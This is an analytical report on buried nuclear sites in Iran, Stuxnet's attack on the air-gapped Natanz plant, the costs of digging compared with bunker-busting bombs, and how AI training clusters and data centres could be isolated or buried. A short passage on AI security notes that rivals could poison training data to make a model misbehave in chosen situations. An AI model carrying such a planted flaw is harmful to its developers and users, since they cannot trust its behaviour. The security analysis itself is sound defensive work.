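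Iran's own statements about the site are not very informative. Ali Larijani, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, confirmed in 2025 that Iran was still using it. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called reports of activity there baseless, according to Ammon News' *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless* (2026). Satellite images clearly show construction at the site, which contradicts the denial on that point.

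### Spreading the programme out

Dispersal prevents a single attack from destroying everything. After a drone attack on a centrifuge factory at Karaj in June 2021, Iran moved some manufacturing to Isfahan and repaired the original plant. Dispersal worked against occasional sabotage, but the June 2025 bombing campaign hit both places.

Iran may be adding another underground site. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) reported on 26 November that work was advancing quickly at a mountain complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security traced the first clearing of land to December 2025 and saw excavation by April 2026. A possible fence could enclose about 12,000 acres. The institute thought the site might have a military use, perhaps for missiles, but found nothing linking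 it to the nuclear programme, so the site is only weak evidence of nuclear dispersal.

In Babayani (2026), *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US*, Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy predicts that Iran will eventually concentrate enrichment, and perhaps weapons work, in one heavily protected place rather than disperse it. He thinks Pickaxe Mountain is the most likely site. One strong site is easier to guard and supply, and moving equipment between sites exposes it on the road. Albright and colleagues note that anything Iran buys abroad for the new tunnels would need checking for sabotage, which deeper burial does not prevent.

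### The 2026 war

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 hardly tested the deepest sites. The attackers bombed Natanz again, but the institute found little new damage at the enrichment plants. At Pickaxe Mountain, the only reported strike hit a vehicle outside the site in early March. WHMI's *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*, citing the Wall Street Journal, presumes that Israel was responsible. Hitting vehicles at the entrance can stop work without penetrating the rock, but one strike does not show that the attackers were trying to do this systematically.

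A memorandum of 17 June committed Iran to keep its nuclear programme as it was, yet construction at the mountain continued rapidly. Ynetnews' *Iran's 'insurance policy'* (2026) reports that images from late June showed vehicles on the roads to the western entrances. Fighting resumed on 7 July, and within a week Trump had named the mountain as a target. On 21 July he said he would not normally announce such a thing, but Iran could do nothing about it. Iran could still reinforce the entrances, as it had during the delays of early 2026.

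Trump threatened Pickaxe Mountain again in September and October. On 2 November he said that American forces "might have to go after" it and could finish the job in an hour (Cook, 2026, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*). By late November they had not attacked. Its depth may be one reason. CSIS attributes the American reluctance to use penetrators on Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan tunnels to "operational caution". But Albright and colleagues thought Pickaxe Mountain had escaped attack in June 2025 largely because it was not yet operating. If so, its depth may have mattered little then.

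### Blocking the entrances

CSIS suggests the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the tunnel entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan in June 2025. This form of functional defeat does not require knowing the layout of the rooms. Images of Isfahan's three entrances taken over the following five months give some idea of how long the effect lasts.

| Entrance | State after the strike of 22 June 2025 |
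|---|---|
| Northern | Iran probably regained access in late June, then closed the entrance to rebuild it. Regular traffic had apparently resumed after about 22 July, and the door appeared open on 20 November. |
| Middle | Iran worked to clear it in September and October. No image had shown the door open by 20 November. |
| Southern | Earth still filled it on 20 November. |

The northern entrance suggests that a determined defender can get back into a tunnel in little more than a week. Iran chose to keep it closed for longer in July while crews strengthened the portal. Iran may also have preferred to keep the southern entrance shut, so its five-month closure does not show that a missile can close a tunnel for that long. Damage further inside could delay a return to work far longer than rubble at the entrance, but the images do not show how much there was.

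To keep a site closed, an attacker would have to watch it constantly and strike whenever crews cleared an entrance. CSIS considers a campaign of bombing Iran every few months unsustainable. Blocking the entrances does not destroy what is inside, but it may be enough if the aim is to stop Iran from using its enriched uranium, because digging the uranium out takes time and heavy machinery that satellites can see.

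### Sending troops

Iran has also prepared for a ground raid. Unlike bombs, soldiers could search the underground rooms, remove uranium and find out what earlier bombing had done. Before the 2025 war, Iran began building a wall around Pickaxe Mountain, which Albright and Burkhard took as a sign that it feared people getting into the tunnels undetected. By September 2025 Iran had finished the wall and was putting up a fence behind it. Albright and colleagues thought that without cameras, motion sensors and watchtowers, these barriers would probably not stop prepared intruders. But the site also has anti-aircraft batteries and a garrison of the Revolutionary Guard, which answers to Iran's supreme leader.

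Backfilled tunnels would probably be a greater obstacle to raiders than the wall. Filling 30 metres of a tunnel as large as those at Pickaxe Mountain takes about 1,400 cubic metres of earth, well over a hundred truckloads. The raiders would have to bring or capture excavators and hold the area while they dug.

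## Air-gapped networks as protection against sabotage

Burial hinders bombs and raiders, but an engineer can carry malicious software into a tunnel on a memory stick. The usual protection against such software is an air gap, which means that the protected computer system has no connection to outside networks. An attacker in another country cannot log in to an air-gapped system, probe it for flaws or send it commands. Malicious software that gets in some other way cannot easily report back or receive new instructions.

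Almost no useful system can operate without any outside contact. Engineers have to bring in software updates, data and replacement equipment, and somebody has to take the results out. Staff and contractors come and go. An air gap moves this traffic from a cable to drives, crates and people, any of which can carry an attack. It also slows software fixes, because someone has to carry in each update by hand, so an isolated network may keep known flaws longer than a connected one.

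### Stuxnet at Natanz

The best-known attack on an isolated network used Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) attributes it to the United States and Israel. Its target was almost certainly the enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Stuxnet would have had to arrive on a removable drive, perhaps months after it first infected computers in Iran. An employee with an infected computer could have carried it in unknowingly.

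Iran had isolated the network before the attack, so the air gap was not a response to Stuxnet, but Stuxnet passes the two-part test as a response to the air gap. Its makers evidently knew about the isolation, and they designed the software to spread widely to improve its chances of reaching a drive that someone would plug in at the plant. As a result, it spread well beyond Natanz. The Iran Primer's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War* puts the number of infected computers at 30,000.

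Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges by changing their speed. In one sequence it raised the speed for 15 minutes, which was meant to bring the wall of the aluminium rotor to 443 metres per second, about as fast as the metal can stand. Around 27 days later it slowed them down for 50 minutes. It also switched off the operators' warnings. The long pauses suggest that the attackers wanted the breakages to look like ordinary faults, which were already common in Iran's IR-1 centrifuges.

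The normal motor frequency written into Stuxnet was 1,064 hertz, and officials told Albright and colleagues that the IR-1 centrifuge's was 1,064 or 1,065. The match is strong evidence of the intended target. It is less certain that the attack worked as designed, because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the makes of motor control that Stuxnet looked for, and the IAEA didn't know either. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things about the plant that the IAEA's inspectors did not.

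### How much damage it did

The usual estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 then installed. Albright and colleagues inferred this from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which showed Iran removing and replacing machines in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 per cent of the machines could fail in a normal year, or at most about 220 in three months. If the loss happened within a single quarter, it was more than four times what normal failures would explain.

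Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, module A26, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each.

| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | Out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Seven months after the worst reading, a third of the module was still out of action. But the plant as a whole recovered much faster, and its output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the lost ones, despite sanctions on nuclear equipment. Slayton estimates that the attack delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

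Some researchers doubt even that. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may in the end have benefited Iran. Bad manufacturing could also explain the failures in A26, although Albright and colleagues note that it would not explain why the machines took so long to break. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. This growth rules out a lasting setback but not a temporary one, since the stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet. During 2010 the plant used more uranium gas than before for the same output, a sign that it was running badly.

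Slayton estimates that the attack cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, mainly because of the intelligence it required. Breaking into a computer is fairly cheap, but wrecking a machine through its computer requires understanding the machine. Engineers often pass on that kind of knowledge only by word of mouth, so the attackers would have needed spies as well as programmers. Slayton adds that both sides probably thought the stakes justified the expense.

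### What Iran changed afterwards

The best-documented changes are in Iran's institutions. Open Briefing's *Iran's cyber posture* says that cyber defence was reportedly raised with the leadership as early as 2005, but that policy took shape only after Stuxnet was discovered. Iran set up a Cyber Defence Command and ran nationwide drills. In March 2012 the supreme leader created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace with authority over all other cyber bodies. INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, lists the National Passive Defence Organisation as the body responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The Iran Primer says that Iran had to take tens of thousands of computers offline.

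Much less is known about what changed at Natanz itself. In mid-November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enriching there without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues thought it might have been repairing damage or clearing Stuxnet out of the plant. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that Iranian experts had taken steps to stop the attack from happening again, but gave no details that outsiders could check. These accounts do not show that Iran restricted removable drives, replaced the controllers or inspected imported parts more closely, though all three would have been sensible.

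Stuxnet got into an air-gapped network by a common method, although its purpose, sabotage, was unusual. In 2021, the Slovak security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious software built for air-gapped networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. Most were for spying. The review could cover only known attacks, so it may understate the use of insiders and tampered equipment, which can leave less of a trace.

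### Isolating a training cluster

AI developers face a similar problem, but a rival may want to steal a model as well as sabotage it. The most valuable target for theft is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of protection for weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), became the usual name for security that could plausibly hold off the most capable states.

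Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. In their design, a developer trains its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated zones within that network that run only software the developer has tested and signed. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI does much of its own research. Such a company could cut its best model off from customers and still get most of the model's value, which would come from work inside the company.

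The enclave lets some data out through hardware that limits the rate. This works because weights are very large and most useful outputs are small. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the developer wants a thief to need a year to copy them out. The limit would then be about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text, which is enough for about 160 people reading answers at 50 tokens a second each. That could support a research team but not a service with millions of users.

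Limiting outward data flow does little to prevent sabotage, because a harmful file travels inward and can be tiny. A training cluster also takes in far more outside material than a centrifuge plant. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, code and images, and a rival could plant examples that teach a model to fail or misbehave in particular situations. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. They concede that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so an air gap leaves this route largely open.

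Attackers could also get in through staff or suppliers. The draft requires two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times, and two to approve critical operations on the weights. But it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Buyers would test a sample of their AI chips on delivery, but someone who altered the design during manufacturing could build in a flaw that bypasses every other protection.

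Isolating a network also cannot stop people from revealing what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away some of the methods behind a better model. A rival with its own chips might need only those methods.

### Isolating a model that serves users

A developer can train a model without outside users, but to sell access to it, the developer has to let customers send requests and receive answers. Many customers also want the model to search the web or operate other software. An attacker can try to exploit each of these connections.

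One alternative is to keep the connection and protect the model inside the computer. Anthropic, with the security company Pattern Labs, has described how "confidential inference" could do this. The processor handles the weights and the user's data in a hardware-isolated area, and proves cryptographically which software it is running before it receives them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the designers of such protections did not have sustained attacks by the most capable states in mind. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computing itself, with a very narrow interface to the outside. Both approaches make theft harder, but neither stops a rival from cutting the power.

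RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, comes closer to an air gap. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models that a developer has already trained. The design has three main parts:

- **Partitions** divide the facility into separate zones, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically get into the others.
- **Data diodes** are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back.
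- **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification for every possible input. RAND wants such proofs for the rules that govern communication between zones.

A single diode protects against theft if it points inward, because the weights can't leave through it, or against intrusion if it points outward, because harmful requests can't enter through it. A model that answers questions needs paths in both directions, so security also depends on the components that filter what passes. Those components need to be proven correct, so they must be simple enough to make that possible.

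The aim is to prevent a rival from reading the weights, the algorithms and the users' data, or changing them unnoticed. But a proof covers only what the specification describes. It does not show that the factory built the chip as designed, or that the model was sound when it arrived. If a rival had already poisoned the training data, the facility would be protecting a sabotaged model.

RAND accepts that the design makes a model less useful, because the facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The model would be poorly suited to work that requires the live internet, and operators could not quickly replace it or repair faults. RAND therefore recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It says builders could start now with proven technology but also calls for detailed design work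 and prototypes, so the complete system is still unproven.

Ordinary data centres fall far short of this. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, concludes that those under construction in the United States are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. NIST, the American standards agency, published only a first draft of its own *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026.

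### Which way a rival would turn

If isolation worked perfectly, a rival who wanted to stop a data centre would have to attack the building, its power or its cooling. Good network security therefore makes physical attack relatively more attractive to a saboteur. RAND's stated goals of confidentiality and integrity do not include availability (keeping the system running). A rival who wanted to steal the weights would gain nothing from bombing them and would try to recruit an employee instead.

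Isolation may also make a physical attack easier by concentrating chips in one place. Under the SL5 draft, each weight enclave has to fit in one facility, and any outbound transfer above the size limit has to be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several sites. A developer worried about bombs would want to spread its chips out, as Iran has tried to do with parts of its nuclear programme. But training a model across scattered sites would probably require fast links, and it is an open question whether encryption can protect long links against a state. The developer may have to choose between one well-isolated target and several less isolated ones.

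The history of Natanz is weak evidence that attackers turn to force when software stops working. The explosion of 2020 and the bombing of 2025 came after Stuxnet, but Stuxnet's discovery left other covert routes open, and the attackers had not been relying on software alone. By January 2010, months before the discovery, the New York Times had reported that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges. Secrecy and the wish to avoid a war explain the choice of software better than deep burial does, since the main halls at Natanz are shallow enough that the GBU-28 could probably have reached them.

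Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain are a better test of whether depth pushes attackers towards insiders and suppliers, because they are so much harder to bomb. In principle it should, because rock doesn't stop a bribed engineer or a tampered pump, and these become more useful relative to bombing as bombing gets harder. A tunnel complex also needs miners, electricians and suppliers of fans and cooling equipment, many of whom learn something about the layout. But everyone and everything going in is easier to search when a site has only a few entrances. Which effect is larger probably depends more on how well the owner controls its staff and purchases than on depth.

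Insiders are also useful for planning a bombing, since an attack like the one on Fordow depends on knowing where the shafts lead. An owner who buries a data centre and disconnects it from outside networks would still have to protect the site's drawings, including copies held by builders and suppliers.

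## What digging and bombing have cost each side

Rock can put a room out of reach of any conventional bomb, but one side has to pay for the tunnels and the other for the bombs. Specialists in missile defence compare this kind of spending with a cost-exchange ratio. *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, a Harvard study in *Science*, defines it as what the defence pays to destroy one missile, divided by what the offence pays to deploy one more. If the ratio is above 1, the offence can add missiles for less than the defence spends on stopping them. The study found a ratio well above 1 for lasers in orbit, even with low estimates of the defence's costs and high estimates of the offence's.

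In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, made the idea a condition for building missile defences (State Department, *Editorial Note*). He wanted defences to be "cost effective at the margin" (Costlow 2022, *A Curious Criterion*). Extra protection had to be so cheap that the other side would see no point in buying more weapons to overcome it. A year later Nitze said the principle also applied to other military systems.

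Digging passes Nitze's test if adding a metre of cover to a buried site costs less than adding a metre of reach to a bomb.

### A metre of cover

Under a 30-degree slope, each metre of level tunnel adds about 0.58 metres of rock overhead, so a crew that wants 50 metres more cover has to dig about 87 metres further. A bomb that hits the slope at a right angle has a shorter path to the tunnel, and the rock along that path grows by only half a metre for each metre dug. The studies that Sepp cites use this stricter measure, the shortest distance to the surface in any direction. By that measure, the crew has to dig 100 metres further.

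Iran's tunnelling costs are not public, and prices vary a great deal with the rock, the lining and the cost of labour. The examples here use $20,000 a metre, a guess at the cost of a plain, road-sized tunnel in hard rock. At that price, 87 metres of tunnel costs $1.7 million. Iran may have to extend all five tunnels at a site with five entrances, which would cost $8.7 million, about the price of replacing one MOP. If the true price per metre were five times higher, extending a single tunnel would cost about as much as one bomb.

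The extra digging does not have to take long. The machines that bored the Channel Tunnel advanced about 50 metres a day at their best, so they could have dug 87 metres in two days. Sepp gives 200 metres a day for tunnels 6 metres wide, which looks optimistic. Crews who drill and blast usually advance a few metres a day and would need about a month.

These sums apply only to a site that is still being planned. The owner of a finished hall cannot lower it by 50 metres and has to dig a new one to go deeper. A hall with Fordow's floor area of 5,000 square metres and a height of 8 metres has a volume of 40,000 cubic metres, the same as 830 metres of tunnel at Pickaxe Mountain's dimensions. At the same price per cubic metre of rock, digging it would cost about $17 million, before any concrete, ventilation or machinery.

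A bunker's entrance tunnel may cost more than its depth. Blast can travel down the tunnel, and Sepp reports that it should be 500 times as long as it is wide to absorb the blast fully. A tunnel 6 metres wide would therefore have to be 3 kilometres long and would cost $60 million, about 35 times as much as the 50 metres of cover. Blast doors are a cheaper substitute, but an attacker can try to break them.

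Some governments avoid the expense of digging deep by placing facilities among civilians. The National Academies noted in 2005 that potential adversaries were increasingly using the basements of tall city buildings. The protection comes largely from the attacker's reluctance to kill the people upstairs.

### Delay and smaller halls

Digging has also taken Iran years. Iran began work on Pickaxe Mountain in 2020, and the site was probably still not ready to enrich uranium in August 2026, according to CSIS. Fordow took between four and ten years, depending on when construction began. Scientific American notes that intelligence reports suggest 2002, while Iran says 2007. The plant was enriching uranium by January 2012.

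Depth cannot explain the whole wait at Pickaxe Mountain, because any enrichment plant takes years to equip and Iran may not have been hurrying. The wait also did not stop the programme, since Natanz and Fordow kept running until the bombing of June 2025. But if depth added even two years to construction, it delayed that one site by as much as the Pentagon thought the bombing had delayed the whole programme.

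Rock also limits the size of a room. A study that Sepp cites recommended chambers no more than 40 feet wide and 45 feet high for a site under 2,000 feet of rock. At that width, matching Fordow's floor area would take 410 metres of hall, probably divided among several chambers with thick rock between them. Cut-and-cover halls can be much wider because builders construct the roof themselves.

Fordow held about 3,000 centrifuges when the war began, and the two plants at Natanz held about 19,000, most of them in the shallow underground halls. These counts are only a rough guide to output, since newer centrifuges enrich more. Depth also may not explain Fordow's small size, because Iran built the plant in secret and a small plant is easier to hide.

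How much Iran gave up by making Fordow smaller than Natanz depends on what it wanted the plant for. Fordow would be a poor substitute for Natanz if the aim was to fuel power stations, which takes a great many centrifuges. But enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes far fewer, so Iran gave up little for that purpose.

### A metre of reach

The attacker's costs are better documented, though the records rarely separate a bomb from the parts and design work bought with it.

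| Item | Amount | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the MOP by 2013 | About $400 million | Press estimate |
| Redesign ordered in 2012 | Up to $98.8 million | Contract maximum |
| Eight bombs, April 2011 | $28.3 million | Contract, with fittings and some design work |
| Eight bombs, August 2011 | $32.1 million | Contract, with fittings and some design work |
| Replacing the 14 bombs dropped in 2025 | Up to $123 million | Budget request |
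| Restocking contract, February 2026 | Up to $125.6 million | Contract record, final price not settled |
| MOPs in stock before June 2025 | About 20 | Outside estimate |

The figures up to 2013 come from Defense Industry Daily. The contracts it lists from July 2009 to April 2012 are worth at most about $290 million in total, so the press estimate of $400 million for the whole programme is plausible. These sums leave out much of what an attacker needs, such as the years that intelligence analysts spent studying Fordow. The attacker also has to dig to build test targets. Defense Industry Daily cites an Israeli press report that the United States spent millions of dollars on a replica of a nuclear facility, buried it under dozens of feet of earth and rock, and then bombed it.

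A MOP cost $3.5 million to $4 million in 2011, or $5 million to $6 million in 2025 prices. Bloomberg's *Boeing on Tap for Contract to Replace Iran Raid's Bunker-Busters* (2025) put the cost of replacing 14 bombs at up to $123 million, or about $8.8 million each. Small orders from a single supplier may explain part of the rise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran* (2026) reports that Boeing owns much of the weapon's intellectual property and software. For the Next Generation Penetrator, the Pentagon wants contracts that let other companies modify the hardware and software, so that suppliers have to compete on price.

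The cost of each extra metre of reach is not public, because the Pentagon has not said how much deeper any redesign made the bomb go. If the 2012 redesign added ten metres, which would be a very large gain in rock, and the whole $98.8 million went on depth, each metre cost $9.9 million. A metre of cover takes 1.73 metres of tunnel, so it costs about $35,000 at the assumed price, or $173,000 if the owner has to extend five tunnels. Even with five tunnels, a metre of cover costs about 2% as much as a metre of reach. Digging would still pass Nitze's test if tunnels cost fifty times as much as assumed. A heavier bomb would not help the attacker much, because weight has to rise far faster than depth.

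This calculation understates the digger's costs in one respect, because a government pays for a redesign once and the better bomb then threatens every site within its new reach. If the owners of 300 planned sites each had to add ten metres of cover over five tunnels, they would spend about $520 million in total, five times the cost of the redesign. If the sites were already finished, new halls at $17 million each would cost about $5 billion. A few bombs could in principle force a lot of digging, since no owner knows which site the attacker would choose.

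In practice, many owners would not have to respond. A site deep inside a mountain may have tens of metres to spare, as Fordow's halls did. Hart cites an estimate that two rocket-boosted penetrators striking in quick succession could reach 40 metres in moderately hard rock. That is much deeper than Young's equation suggests for two MOPs, but only half the depth of Fordow. The attacker also has to buy enough bombs to carry out the threat. Replacing the 12 that fell on Fordow costs about $105 million, which would pay for more than five kilometres of tunnel at the assumed price.

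A long tunnel network can be expensive even at a low cost per metre. Hart mentions reports that China's underground network is 5,000 kilometres long. At $20,000 a metre, it would have cost $100 billion, though China built it over decades and probably paid much lower wages.

### Scarce bombs and bombers

The United States may have run short of MOPs after a single raid. Before the raid, CSIS believed that about 20 were available, according to National Security Journal. If so, six were left afterwards, enough for one shaft at the rate used on Fordow. The estimate is shaky because it matches the number that the Air Force had ordered by 2015, although crews had dropped many MOPs in tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine says it is unclear how many the United States has built or still has. In an October 2026 analysis, CSIS said very few might be left, according to bankingnews.gr's *Αποκάλυψη CSIS*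 (2026).

The Pentagon expected work on the replacements to finish between September 2028 and May 2030, three to five years after the B-2s dropped the original bombs. HigherGov's *FA868126CB001* (2026), a record of the restocking contract, lists 27 tail kits and "15 components", which is too vague to give a number of complete bombs. The Pentagon announced a limit of $61.5 million, about half the total in the record. That limit was probably the most Boeing could spend before it and the Pentagon agreed on a final price. Once this work is done, the Air Force plans to stop making MOPs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so any later order would have to be for the successor.

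Only the B-2 carries the MOP in service. The United States built 21 of these bombers for about $45 billion, including development, and has 19 left. The Air Force bought the B-2 for nuclear war with the Soviet Union and would have it anyway, so that sum shouldn't be added to the price of reaching bunkers. The size of the fleet limits an attack. Even with every B-2 ready to fly, which never happens, the Air Force could drop only 38 MOPs in one wave, enough for six on each of six shafts.

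The June 2025 raid used 125 aircraft, including fighters, tankers and seven B-2s, more than a third of the B-2 fleet. The load was 14 bombs with a combined nominal weight of 420,000 pounds, of which about 75,000 pounds was explosive. *How the US bombarded Iranian nuclear sites while avoiding detection* (Amiri and Kinnard, 2025) mistakenly counts all 420,000 pounds as explosives.

A defender can exploit these shortages cheaply. Sepp describes dummy air vents with heaters inside, which resemble the warm exhaust of a real ventilation system in satellite images. If an attacker dropped six MOPs on a dummy, it would waste $53 million and use up a large part of its stock. The trick would be harder at a site like Fordow, which American specialists had watched since before Iran finished it.

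### Whether digging is cheaper

Raymond Jeanloz, who helped write the National Academies' 2005 study, told NPR that one of its major conclusions was that "it's cheaper and easier for someone to dig deeper" than to penetrate that far. The calculations above support this for a new site in a mountain, by such a wide margin that an error in the guessed tunnelling price would hardly matter. The case is weaker for a finished hall, and weaker still for a cut-and-cover bunker. To go deeper, the bunker's owner has to dig out and refill the whole pit, and eventually has to switch to a tunnel.

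James Tegnelia, the director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reached a similar verdict in March 2008, writing to the Senate that "in this contest, the defense is prevailing" and that American weapons risked falling further behind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth* explains that his agency had sent a team to Tora Bora in Afghanistan the previous August to inspect caves that American aircraft had bombed. The damage was less than the agency had believed. This evidence is valuable because the team went inside the caves, which nobody has been able to do at Fordow. But Tegnelia was talking about results and did not compare costs. His agency was also developing the MOP, and a gloomy report helped the case for funding it.

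Both verdicts assume that the attacker has to reach the rooms. Costlow retells an example from *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, a 1960 RAND book by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, in which Allied planners in the Second World War looked for the cheapest way to sink enemy ships. This was the wrong goal, because the Allies only needed to stop the ships from doing their job, and mines might do that for less money. Functional defeat applies the same reasoning to bunkers. The United States dropped about $105 million worth of bombs on Fordow and probably put the plant out of action, although no series of MOPs could have reached its halls through the rock. Another 50 metres of rock would have helped Iran very little if the shafts had stayed open.

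Functional defeat therefore makes depth a poor measure of who is winning, but the attacker has to keep paying for it. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million. If closing an entrance takes two, the attacker spends $4 million to make the defender bring in excavators for perhaps a week or two, and must spend it again whenever the defender reopens the entrance. The defender probably spends less in this exchange too, but the attacker may still think the strikes are worthwhile because the site cannot work normally until the entrance is cleared.

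Costlow's main objection is that failing Nitze's test should not by itself rule out a weapon. An American aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion and an enemy could surely sink one for much less, yet nobody cancels carriers for that reason. The decision depends on how much a government values the result. The test also assumes that the rival knows the true costs and has money to spare for a response. Costlow was arguing for missile defence, which usually fails the test, so he had reason to look for faults in it, but his objection is sound. The United States is far richer than Iran, and $123 million is a small part of its defence budget. It could keep paying fifty times as much per metre as Iran if stopping an Iranian bomb mattered enough. For the next few years, its supply of MOPs and B-2s limits it more than money does.

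## What it would take to bury AI compute

Fordow was fairly easy to bury because a plant that enriches uranium for bombs needs only a small hall and little electricity. A data centre that trains the most capable AI models is far bigger, and it uses about as much electricity as the city of San Diego and turns it into heat. To bury one, its owner would have to dig out far more space and remove far more heat than Iran did.

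### A campus in 2026

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented large campuses. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that all eight buildings were running by 1 November 2026, 29 months after crews began clearing the land.

| Feature | Abilene, November 2026 |
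|---|---|
| IT power | 824 megawatts (MW) |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion |
| Floor area | About 4 million square feet (370,000 square metres) |
| AI chips | Up to 400,000 |
| Racks | About 5,600 |
| Time to first working building | 16 months |
| Time to all eight | 29 months |

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI. The floor area comes from the site's developer, Crusoe (2025), which designed each building for up to 50,000 NVIDIA chips. A rack is a cabinet that holds 72 chips, so a full building has about 700 racks.

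The buildings themselves are light. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) describes one of them as a single-storey structure of 484,960 square feet, with a steel frame and insulated metal panels. Its estimated cost was $292 million, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for each building with its chips and equipment.

Colossus 2 in Memphis is larger than Abilene, with 1,246 MW of IT power by the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028. These are estimates, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. A site with one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of IT power is a reasonable test case for burial because it is close in size to the largest sites now running.

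### Room for the racks

Space is the easy part. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's plan for NVIDIA's newest racks, allows 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack, or about 4,400 racks per gigawatt. Supermicro's building block has fewer, with 16 racks for every 5 megawatts, or 3,200 per gigawatt, presumably because some of the power goes to storage, networking and cooling. NVIDIA fits 40,000 chips into 100 megawatts, or about 5,600 racks per gigawatt.

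A rack is a little over 2 metres tall and covers about half a square metre of floor, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The 4,400 racks alone would cover about 2,200 square metres, less than half the floor of Fordow. The site also needs room for aisles, pipes, pumps, network switches and electrical equipment. If it has 10 square metres of floor per rack to fit all of this, and the halls are 8 metres high, it needs 44,000 square metres of floor and 352,000 cubic metres of space. That is nearly nine times the size of Fordow's halls.

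Digging that much rock would cost about $150 million at the tunnelling price assumed earlier for Iran, about $420 per cubic metre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the full cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the digging would add less than half a per cent.

The allowance of 10 square metres per rack may be too tight. Abilene uses about 65, though its developer was building on open land in Texas and had little reason to save space. With Abilene's layout, a gigawatt site would need about 290,000 square metres of floor space and a volume of 2.3 million cubic metres. Sepp reported that chambers at a very deep site could be at most 40 feet wide, and at that width even the compact layout would need 3.6 kilometres of hall. Long, separate halls would also make it harder to pack racks closely, which engineers do so that the chips can exchange data quickly.

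### A gigawatt of heat

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. In the newest data centres, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a larger water circuit, which carries it outside. The flow that circuit needs follows from a simple formula:

flow = power ÷ (heat capacity of water × rise in temperature)

Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules, and a gigawatt is a billion joules a second. If the water warms by 10 °C on its way through the halls, the flow has to be:

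1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 23,900 kilograms a second

That is about 24 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. At 3 metres a second, the water would need a pipe about 3.2 metres wide, and a second pipe to bring it back. Both would fit, one above the other, in a tunnel as large as those at Pickaxe Mountain. Letting the water warm by 20 °C would halve the flow needed. Getting the heat out of the mountain would therefore be a large but ordinary engineering job.

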